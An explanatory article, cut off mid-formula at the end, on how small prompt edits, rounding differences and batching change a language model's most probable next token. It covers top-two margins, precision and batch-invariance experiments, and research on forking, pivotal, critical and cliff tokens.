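# How small changes to a prompt switch a language model's next token and continuation

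## How a model chooses its next token and what a switching point is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants produce answers by running the model repeatedly, each time picking one token and adding it to the text. A small change to the prompt, such as a different word or an extra space, can change which token is most probable at some step. Because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, the rest of the answer may then change too, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in its conclusion. A switching point is a place where the most probable token changes. Researchers disagree about how common switching points are, what causes them, and how much a single switch matters to a long text.

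### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token in English. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may assign different tokens to "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front, so an edit that a reader would hardly notice can change the model's input. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives 151,936 entries for Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

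The network converts each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers use attention. At each position, the network computes how closely that position matches each earlier one and blends in information from the earlier positions in proportion to the match. After the last layer, the vector at the final position, called the hidden state h, contains what the network has extracted from the whole text so far.

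Every token i in the vocabulary has a vector w_i of its own and a constant b_i. The network scores the token by multiplying w_i and h entry by entry, adding up the products and adding the constant:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The result is the token's logit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently between runs, uses a small example with a hidden state of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5). A token with the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero then has a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The vectors w_i and the constants are fixed after training, so a token's logit differs between two prompts only if the hidden state differs.

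Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the sampling temperature, a positive number that the user or the application sets. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate its effect with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four tokens. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At T = 0.1 the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, and at T = 10 all four probabilities are between 0.23 and 0.27. The probabilities become more equal as the temperature rises, but their order stays the same because every logit is divided by the same positive number. No temperature can therefore make "the" more probable than "all".

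The last step, called decoding, is to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up in about a third of draws at T = 1. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software offering this setting usually applies the greedy rule instead. Jurafsky and Martin consider greedy text too generic and repetitive for most uses. Experimenters still favour greedy decoding because it removes the random draw, so any difference between two runs must have some other cause.

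Whichever rule is used, the program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. After "all" is added, the input is "So long and thanks for all", and the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit.

### The top-two margin and the switching point

The top-two margin is the highest logit minus the second-highest. At temperature T, the top token is exp(margin / T) times as probable as the runner-up, whatever the other logits are. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (van den Bosch, 2026) reports a median margin of 3.0 in text from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. So at T = 1, the top token was at least twenty times as probable as the runner-up at half of the positions.

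Now suppose the choice is close. Tokens A, B and C have logits of 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, and T = 1. The margin between A and B is 0.2. A small edit to the prompt lowers A's logit by 0.3 without changing the others. The table shows A's logit at 5.0, 4.8 (tied with B) and 4.7.

| | A's logit 5.0 | A's logit 4.8 | A's logit 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Probability of B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
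| Probability of C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Greedy choice | A | tie | B |

After the edit, a sampler would draw A slightly less often, about 46 times in a hundred instead of 54, but a greedy decoder would switch from always picking A to always picking B. The switching point lies where A's logit has fallen by exactly 0.2 and the margin is zero. At that point the greedy choice changes abruptly, while the probabilities change at the same gradual rate as on either side of it.

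A switching point is a place, along some change to the input, where the first-ranked next token changes and the top-two margin is zero. Real prompts change by whole tokens, so two prompts will normally lie on either side of such a point. An experimenter observes a flip, with token A in first place under one prompt and token B under the other. Finding the point itself takes a continuous path, for example one that gradually blends the input vectors of one prompt into those of the other. The logits vary continuously along such a path, so a flip between its two ends implies at least one tie for first place on the way. At an exact tie, greedy decoding typically returns whichever of the tied tokens comes first in the vocabulary.

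Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write out the exact condition for a flip. Let Δz stand for the change in a token's logit. The leader A loses first place if and only if there is some rival v for which

Δz(v) − Δz(A) > z(A) − z(v)

A rival token overtakes the leader only if its gain on the leader exceeds the original gap between them. In the example, B was 0.2 behind and gained 0.3, whereas C would have needed to gain more than 3.0. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is elementary algebra, but it shows that the size of a disturbance doesn't by itself determine whether the token switches. A large disturbance that raises or lowers all the logits equally leaves the top token unchanged, while a tiny one that pushes the top two logits in opposite directions may be enough to switch it.

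*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives a limit on how much a change in the logits can move the probabilities. If s is the difference between the largest and the smallest change in any logit, the amount of probability that passes from some tokens to others (the total variation distance) is at most tanh(s / 4T). With s = 0.3 and T = 1, the limit is 0.075. The example almost reaches it because a given change in logits moves the most probability when two tokens are nearly level. The paper also shows that the greedy token cannot change as long as the margin exceeds s. Small changes in the logits therefore always produce small changes in the probabilities, but they can change the greedy token only where the margin was already small.

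Two tokens, A and B, have equal logits when (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B) = 0, which describes a flat surface in the space of hidden states. Liang and colleagues treat each step of generation as a classification with the vocabulary as its classes. In this view, the space is divided into regions, one for each token that can have the highest logit, and a switch occurs when the hidden state crosses a border between regions. The borders are flat only in that space. The prompt passes through all the network's layers to produce the hidden state, so a straight path from one prompt to another may cross the same border more than once.

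The algebra of the final step can't show whether a small edit to the prompt causes only a small change in the logits. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports that minor edits and paraphrases shift next-token probabilities only modestly. Its main test of how smoothly the model responds adds small random noise to the input vectors of 100 prompts from maths, science and coding benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence about the typical case, but random noise in the vectors is different from replacing "now" with "not", and some one-word edits surely have larger effects.

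### Token, wording and outcome

The next token can change without changing the wording of a text. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026), a study of ways to speed up the generation of structured data in a fixed format, describes such a case with a small Qwen model. After an opening brace and a line break, the format required an indent, which the model could begin with a token for one space (logit 16.88) or a token for three (16.63). Greedy decoding chose the single space and kept splitting the text into short tokens, such as three for "house", so the output used about 40% more tokens overall. On a second system, slightly different arithmetic reversed the 0.25 margin, so the three-space token scored higher. The characters required by the format are the same in both versions, but the values the model fills in later may differ because the tokens before them do.

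The wording of a continuation can change without changing its outcome, such as the final answer it gives. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same prompts in two number formats that round differently. On school maths problems, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced identical tokens in both formats for 41% of prompts and the same final answer for 58%. The gap was far wider for Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks, where 26.2% of the programs were identical token for token but 97.6% gave the same result when run.

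On 19 of 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right in one format and wrong in the other, but its total score changed by only one point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. It solved only about 27% of the problems with the bare prompt. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% with its usual prompt format, switched between right and wrong on only 2%. Perhaps a format change affects correctness more often when the model has no firm answer, but two models are too few to establish that.

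Some tokens change the outcome of the text that follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. It answers Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. Bigelow and colleagues expected most of the probable alternatives at any position to change only surface features, and called the exceptions forking tokens. Forks can also change what a software agent does. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent for which a few different tokens determine whether it looks up an order or passes the dispute to a human.

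The most likely next token may not begin the most likely text (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*). A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In the worked example, A has a probability of 0.54 and B has 0.44. If the most likely continuation after A has a probability of 0.5 and the one after B has 0.8, the text that begins with B is more likely, at about 0.35 against 0.27. A switching point concerns only the next token. Liang and colleagues define a separate boundary for whole texts, which consists of the prompts for which two complete outputs tie as the most likely.

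### Where the change comes from

Editing the prompt can change the first-ranked token. So can a different token earlier in the answer, whether a sampler drew it or an experimenter inserted it, because each token in the answer becomes part of the input for the next. Even when every token is the same, two runs can produce slightly different logits, because not all systems round numbers the same way.

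In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under varied conditions. Changes to the arithmetic alone switched labels only where the two leading labels were nearly tied. Changing the input by shifting the position numbers that some of the models attach to their tokens, while keeping the text the same, switched labels across a wide range of confidence. If each step of generation is a classification over the vocabulary, the same difference should appear in language models, though the classifiers were small networks trained from scratch on tasks such as sorting reviews and news stories.

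Suppose rounding changes a single token, at position 40, in one of two runs. From position 41 on, the runs have different inputs, which cause most of the later differences. Many experiments therefore record the first divergence, the first position at which two texts contain different tokens. According to *Chaos in reason* (2026), a disturbance typically stays in the hidden states before that position without changing any tokens, and may even shrink, but the distance between the two runs jumps when the tokens first differ.

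Competing accounts of switching emphasize different parts of this process. The simplest attributes a switch to a near-tie between two tokens, which any small change can break. Work that follows the approach of Bigelow and colleagues focuses on the few tokens that determine the rest of a text. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derive the switch from a competition for the model's attention. In their theory, this competition determines, before the answer begins, when the switch will happen. Others study generation as a dynamical system and disagree over whether it is chaotic, as *Chaos in reason* suggests, or settles down after a disturbance. The accounts disagree about how common switching points are, whether anyone can predict a switch, how temperature affects it, and whether the effect of a switched token grows or fades over a long text.

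## The view that a switch is a near-tie between two tokens

According to the near-tie account, the margin between the top two tokens at each position determines how easily the token there can change. The support for this account is partly mathematical and partly from experiments that keep the prompt the same and change only how numbers are rounded.

### How far the top token is from a switch

Let m be the margin between the two highest logits. If every logit changes by less than m/2, the top token stays first. Its logit falls by less than m/2 and any other token's rises by less than m/2, so no token can close a gap of m or more. With top logits of 5.0 and 4.8, m is 0.2, so the top token stays first if every logit changes by less than 0.1. If they change by 0.1, the two tokens could tie at 4.9.

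The exact condition for a flip requires the change in each token's logit, whereas this condition requires only the largest change. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses it to estimate where rounding could alter a token, and *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to small changes in a model's weights. The condition is conservative because, as Du and colleagues note, the largest change usually belongs to a token ranked far from the top, where it doesn't affect the choice.

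The margin also corresponds to a distance in the space of hidden states. Since each logit is w · h + b, the margin between tokens 1 and 2 is

m = (w_1 − w_2) · h + (b_1 − b_2)

Adding a vector δ to the hidden state h changes the margin by (w_1 − w_2) · δ. For a δ of a given length, the margin shrinks most when δ points in the direction opposite to w_1 − w_2, and it then shrinks by |w_1 − w_2| × |δ|, where the bars stand for length. The shortest change that brings the two tokens level therefore has length

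|δ| = m / |w_1 − w_2|

If m = 0.2 and |w_1 − w_2| = 2, that length is 0.1. Any longer step in the same direction puts token 2 ahead.

Most changes of length 0.1 would not produce a tie, because they point in other directions. A change at right angles to w_1 − w_2 does not affect the margin, whatever the change's length. TinyLlama's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and a random vector with that many numbers typically has only about 1/45 of its length along any chosen direction (45 is roughly the square root of 2,048). A random change would therefore typically need a length of about 4.5 to close the margin of 0.2.

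A third token can be closer to a tie with the leader in this space than the runner-up is. If its logit is 0.5 below the leader's and its vector differs from the leader's by a length of 10, the shortest path to a tie is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, half the distance for the runner-up. So the margin is an imperfect guide to how small a change in the hidden state could cause a switch.

### Rounding as a natural experiment

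Rounding errors are a good test of this account because they are small and unrelated to the meaning of the prompt. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result of a long sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits and so stores the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

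Computing a logit takes many additions. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how much work arrives at once. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying batch size as the main cause of such differences, rather than the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number and version of the GPUs can also change greedy outputs.

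Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts, which all had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they gave Feynman's place of birth, where 992 of the 1,000 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so a near-tie is plausible, although the lab did not report the margin between the two tokens.

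The lab also rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers (matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step called normalisation) so that the order of the additions for each request is the same at every batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new versions are slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the method.

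### Where rounding flips tokens

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the margin at every position. They ran passages of text through Qwen2.5-0.5B twice on their own and once in a batch of 32. The text was fixed, so a flip at one position could not alter the input at later ones. The two solo runs agreed at every position. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 positions (4.3%) with a margin below 0.05.

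Even among the near-ties, only 4.4% flipped. Rounding often left the margin unchanged and must have widened it in some other cases.

Larger rounding errors do not seem to explain why near-ties flipped more often. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the size of the errors with eight features of the run, including batch size, position in the text and the model's uncertainty. None changed the typical error by more than about 30%, and the errors were slightly smaller where the model was uncertain.

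The number format had a far larger effect. The table shows a separate run in three common formats, each with the same number of positions.

| Format | Bits for the digits | Smallest non-zero change in the margin | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (32-bit) | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 (16-bit) | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

Each additional bit of precision halves the gap between neighbouring numbers that a format can store. The smallest change should therefore be 2^3 = 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 2^13 = 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32. The measured ratios were 8.00 and 8,192. The number of flips rose about sevenfold from float16 to bfloat16, which is roughly what the near-tie account implies. Margins close to zero were spread fairly evenly, so errors eight times as large should be able to flip the token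 at about eight times as many positions.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found the same dependence on number format in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the batch size switched the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts in bfloat16 and 0.4% in float16. In float32, it changed no token at any position Khatri checked.

The limit of 0.05 applies only to that one model, format and batch comparison. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16 using three methods that should be mathematically equivalent to generating one token at a time, including one that processed prompts in batches of four. Together, the three methods produced 296 texts that differed from the standard ones. The margin at the first divergence was never above 0.375, and 10.9% of all positions had margins in that range. That maximum is several times higher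 than in the float16 experiment, which is consistent with bfloat16 being the coarser format.

Flips are usually between the model's two most likely tokens. Chu and colleagues compared batched and unbatched runs of five models on maths and programming tasks, counting only positions before the first divergence. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. In four of the models, the tokens chosen by the two runs were the two most likely in 94% to 99% of flips, and both were always among the three most likely.

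The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was trained to reason step by step, and it fits the account much less well. Only 70% of its flips were between the top two tokens, and in about 10% the alternative token ranked below 50th. Chu and colleagues tried to remove all its flips by rechecking every token whose margin was below a threshold. A threshold of 16 caught them all, but a threshold of 8 missed some. At a margin of 8 and a temperature of 1, the top token is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up, so the flips it missed were hardly near-ties. By the half-margin condition, rounding errors must have moved some logit by at least 4, which is more than the largest change the team had measured beforehand (3.88).

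### Training a model to have wider margins

If near-ties cause flips, widening the margin between the top two tokens should reduce flips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems with an extra penalty whenever this margin fell below a target. They compared the result with the same model after ordinary training on the same problems.

With the highest target, a margin of 1.5, the number of flips fell from 197 to 128 in about 30,000 steps, a reduction of 35%. The share of answers that differed between batched and unbatched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A lower target of 0.375 reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9, but reduced flips by only 10%.

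The median margin at the remaining flips was 0.125 under every target, and the rounding errors were as large as before. This fits the near-tie account, since the extra training left fewer positions with margins small enough for those errors to flip the token. But the training also changed the model's answers, so this isn't a clean test. The benefit did not carry over from maths to programming tasks.

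### Comparing two 16-bit formats

Du and colleagues studied the mechanism in more detail by comparing two number formats, bfloat16 and float16. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different greedy outputs in the two formats. The rate per output is much higher than the rate per token because one flip anywhere in a long text makes the two outputs differ.

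Their most detailed measurements come from TinyLlama on 100 school maths problems, 59 of which led to different texts. The median margin was about 0.00001 or less at the positions where the texts diverged, and 5.9 at comparable positions in the texts that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16. Exact ties are common in this format because it can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. For example, it rounds logits of 17.03 and 17.05 to 17, whereas float16 stores them as different values.

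The disturbance was no larger in the runs that diverged than in the runs that agreed. Near the end of the network, the hidden states in the two formats were on average 1.02 apart where the texts diverged and 1.14 apart where they agreed. This is perhaps the strongest evidence that the margin, rather than the amount of rounding error, determined where these flips occurred.

Du and colleagues also applied the model's final scoring step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which token ranked first at each layer. One layer before the end, the final top token already ranked first in 90% of the cases where the texts agreed, but in only 39% of those where they diverged. The near-ties thus tended to occur where the token ranking was still changing late in the network.

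The team then tested five predictions by changing the calculation:

1. Sorting the logits into bins 0.001 wide, and treating logits in the same bin as tied, should not help. The two formats' logits typically differ by about 0.026, far more than the width of a bin.
2. Multiplying all the logits by a constant should not help, because it enlarges the margin and the disturbance equally.
3. Recalculating only the top two logits in 32-bit arithmetic should make the outputs agree more often.
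4. Recalculating the whole vocabulary's logits in this way should bring no further gain.
5. Extending the 32-bit arithmetic to earlier parts of the network should reduce agreement.

All five predictions held. The table gives the results for TinyLlama on the maths problems, but omits multiplication by a constant, which had no effect. "At near-ties" means the change applied only at steps where the margin was below 0.001, about 1% of the total.

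| Change to the calculation | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Sort logits into bins, at near-ties | 41% |
| Recalculate the top two logits in 32-bit, at near-ties | 63% |
| Recalculate all logits in 32-bit, at near-ties | 63% |
| Recalculate all logits in 32-bit, at every step | 60% |
| Extend the 32-bit calculation to the final normalisation | 44% |
| Run the whole network in 32-bit, with weights stored in the two 16-bit formats | 88% |
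| Run the whole network in 32-bit, with 32-bit weights | 100% |

The second prediction would hold under any account, because rescaling the logits, like changing the temperature, cannot reorder them. The third and fourth are more informative. Correcting two logits worked as well as correcting all 32,000 in TinyLlama's vocabulary, as one would expect if only two tokens are competing in these flips.

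Agreement fell from 63% to 44% when 32-bit arithmetic covered a slightly larger part of the network, although more precise arithmetic might be expected to bring the two runs closer together. Du and colleagues explain that a partial change to the arithmetic also alters the logits at positions where the runs had agreed, and so can cause new flips. The drop does not show that more precision lowers agreement in general, because the last two rows of the table show agreement rising to 88% when 32-bit arithmetic covered the whole network and to 100% when the weights were in 32-bit format too.

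The 32-bit correction at near-ties also left many differences in place. It acted on 30 of the 59 prompts whose outputs differed and fixed 22. The other 29 had margins of 0.001 or more where the texts diverged. Du and colleagues attribute these 29 differences to errors that had built up earlier in the network. The mean margin across all 59 was 0.015, so most of the 29 probably had small margins just above the threshold.

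The near-tie explanation stops working when coarser arithmetic is used throughout the model. Du and colleagues first used an 8-bit format for only the final scoring step and compared the results with bfloat16. TinyLlama's outputs diverged at a median margin of 0.0625, and correcting every step with a margin below 0.25 made all 100 outputs identical. When they used 8-bit arithmetic in all the layers, 90% of outputs differed, and the correction reduced that by only one percentage point. The correction also failed completely on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the exception in the batching experiments. All 100 of that model's outputs differed between the two 16-bit formats, typically within the first ten tokens. Du and colleagues link this to unstable and sometimes invalid numbers inside the network when it runs in float16.

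### The objection from changed words

Most of these experiments involve tiny disturbances, but changing a word can cause a large one. Khatri found that near the start of the network, rounding typically changed the hidden state by about 0.3% of its length, compared with about 100% when two runs were processing different tokens. Rounding errors also grew very little from layer to layer, so they remained small at the output. Chu and colleagues found that once a token differed, the vectors the network stores for attention changed 12 to 82 times as much as under rounding alone, even in the last layer.

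These figures apply to the position of the changed token. Changing a word 200 tokens earlier may have much less influence on the next token, but the effect could still exceed the margin.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded a margin below 0.05 at only 4.3% of positions, but a margin below 2 at 75%. An edit that changed the gap between the top two tokens by 2 logits could therefore flip up to three-quarters of the positions, if it pushed in the right direction at each one. A small margin would then no longer identify a few vulnerable positions. The exact condition for a flip would still hold but would explain little, and the main question would be why the edit raised one token so much relative to another.

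Defenders of the near-tie account can reply that minor edits usually have modest effects, as *Entropy-informed Decoding* reports. Li and colleagues extend the idea of fragile predictions to multiple-choice questions with typos, irrelevant additions and changed formatting. They identify correct answers that have only a small margin over a wrong option, and train the model to avoid such small margins. In most of their tests, this improved accuracy on the answer option where the model did worst. But their method also penalises patterns in which several correct options lose probability to the same wrong one, so wider margins may not fully explain the gain.

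In the text classifiers that Kasa and colleagues trained, shifting the position numbers switched even labels that were not nearly tied, which is evidence against the near-tie view. If language models behave similarly, near-ties explain flips from rounding but only some of the flips from edited prompts. The view could still hold in a weaker form, in which a smaller margin only makes a flip more likely. Experiments with reworded prompts can test this.

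The margin also doesn't measure how a flip would change the rest of the text. "Queens" and "New York City" could be as closely tied as "yes" and "no".

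## The view that a few tokens decide the rest of the text

A second group of researchers measures the model's final answers instead of the margin. They keep or replace one token, let the model finish the text many times, and count how often it gives each answer. They think a few tokens largely determine the answer and most hardly affect it.

### Resampling a text at every token

In December 2024, Bigelow and colleagues proposed this view as the Forking Tokens Hypothesis. They limited it to alternative tokens that the model is likely to produce, because inserting an improbable word such as "coconut" would change the course of almost any story.

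Their method starts with one answer from the model, usually decoded greedily, called the base text. At each position, they consider up to ten tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each token, they keep the base text up to that position, add the token and sample 30 continuations, or rollouts. A second language model extracts the final answer from each rollout. The shares of rollouts that end in each answer form the token's outcome distribution. The position's outcome distribution is the average of these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

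Suppose the next token is "2021" with probability 0.6 or "2024" with probability 0.4. The answer is Queen Elizabeth in 90% of rollouts after "2021" and 10% after "2024". At this position, the share of rollouts that answer Queen Elizabeth is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the base text continues with "2021", the share jumps to about 0.9 at the next position, and this jump marks the fork.

Bigelow and colleagues look for such jumps with change-point detection. At each position in the text, they measure how far the outcome distribution is from the one at the start. They then fit straight segments to the resulting curve, using a statistical model that estimates how many change points there are and where. They count a text as having a change point if at least one is more than nine times as probable as none.

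This test can overlook a fork that the base text did not take, because an alternative token with a probability of 6% barely changes the average for its position, even if it leads to a different answer. Survival analysis, a method used to study deaths and equipment failures, covers these cases. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of the alternative tokens whose outcome distributions differ from the base token's by more than a set distance. Survival is the probability of getting through the text without sampling any of these tokens.

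The preprint gives survival as one minus the product of the hazards, which looks like a misprint. The standard formula is the product of the chances of avoiding each hazard:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 0.1 at each of two positions, the standard formula gives a survival probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the printed one gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The result of the printed formula can never fall as the text gets longer, yet Bigelow and colleagues describe survival as gradually decreasing. Under the standard formula, many small hazards can make survival unlikely. For example, a hazard of 1% at each of 150 positions gives a survival probability of 0.22.

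### Results for GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, using about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The survival column uses a distance threshold of 0.6.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
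| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (a story with one of two given endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

Some forks occurred where a reader would expect them. One HotpotQA question asked for the name of an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin" at position 34. After that, nearly all rollouts gave the answer as Mia Sara, who was born in 1967.

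Other deciding tokens were punctuation marks. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most probable answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The bracket introduced a remark that the solution didn't need. The correct answer, 21, was the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through.

Some change points are unsurprising because the token is part of the final answer and so settles it. In LastLetter, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the answer, and AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end. The hypothesis is more interesting for forks such as the bracket, which come well before the answer and are not part of it.

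The survival figures are harder to accept. Bigelow and colleagues describe most CoinFlip outcomes as static, with the answer certain from the beginning. But a survival of 0.20 implies an 80% chance of drawing a forking token. Where the answer is otherwise certain, a distance of 0.6 means that at least 42% of the rollouts after that token give another answer. If similar forks occur in texts with harmless substitutions, about a third of all texts sampled from the start (0.8 × 0.42 = 0.34) should end with a different answer, so the answer would be far from certain at the beginning.

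The weighting may be partly responsible. According to the preprint, each rollout counts in proportion to its probability, although sampling already produces probable texts more often. Short texts tend to have much higher probabilities than long ones, so a few short rollouts out of 30 could dominate the result. The two tests also give different results about which texts are fragile, since the number of change points in a text has almost no correlation with its survival.

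### Pivotal, critical and high-entropy tokens

Other researchers have looked for deciding tokens mainly to improve training. Their definitions differ enough that a token can count as deciding under one but not another.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) defines pivotal tokens by their effect on the probability of a correct answer. The search for these tokens compares this probability at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the difference is below a set threshold, the search goes no further in that stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, down to single tokens. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every position, but it can miss pivotal tokens when the probability falls and then recovers within a stretch.

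In the report's example, GPT-4o began a maths problem with a 31% chance of success. Sampling the token "negative" (probability 0.31, against 0.66 for the top token) made success likely. A later token with a probability of 0.12 put the solution at risk again. At a temperature of 1, the two tokens' logits were about 0.8 and 2.0 below those of the top tokens, so neither choice was the kind of near-tie that rounding usually flips.

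*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) defines critical tokens so that they occur only in wrong solutions. The researchers sampled 64 continuations after each token and picked the first token from which none reached a correct answer and after which the success rate stayed below 5% at every later token. In one solution this token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

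Lin and colleagues found a critical token in all 100 wrong solutions from the MATH dataset and 99 of 100 from GSM8K, and took this as evidence that critical tokens exist. The definition almost guarantees that result, because a wrong solution normally ends with no chance of success. There must then be some first token after which the chance stays close to zero, even if it had been falling for a hundred tokens. Replacing the token is a better test. When the model had to choose a different token there, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, so many of these tokens did remove a real chance of success. Most of them, 65% in GSM8K and 87% in MATH, differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error.

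Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, also use the term "critical token", for tokens in correct solutions. They replace a token in turn with the second and third most probable alternatives, continue greedily from each, and call the token critical if both answers are wrong. Across five models, between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical. Most of these were numbers, which makes sense because changing a digit in a calculation usually makes the result wrong.

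*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, defines "forking" tokens as the 20% with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training Qwen3 models on these tokens alone worked as well as training on all tokens, and sometimes better. That makes them useful for learning, but a token can qualify without anyone checking whether it affects the outcome of the text. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) define critical tokens as those that decide the answer and about which the model is unusually uncertain. They found such tokens in a small GPT-2 model at the steps where it had to add numbers longer than those in its training. Because uncertainty is part of the definition, the study can't show that models are generally uncertain about the tokens that decide an answer.

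### Cliff tokens

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search so far. A cliff token is one at which the probability of reaching the correct answer drops sharply. Unlike a critical token, it doesn't have to reduce that probability to zero.

Ko and colleagues tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters: three from the Qwen3 family, three from Llama 3 and one from Gemma 3. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (school maths), 100 from MATH500 (harder maths) and 30 from the AIME 2025 competition. At every position, they sampled 64 rollouts and recorded the share that reached the correct answer. To save computing time, they stopped once this share had been zero for 20 tokens in a row.

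With only 64 rollouts, the measured share fluctuates even if nothing has changed, so the required drop depends on the size of the expected fluctuation. Let p be the success rate just before a token and p′ the rate just after it. The token is a cliff if

p − p′ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √[ p(1 − p)/64 + p′(1 − p′)/64 ]

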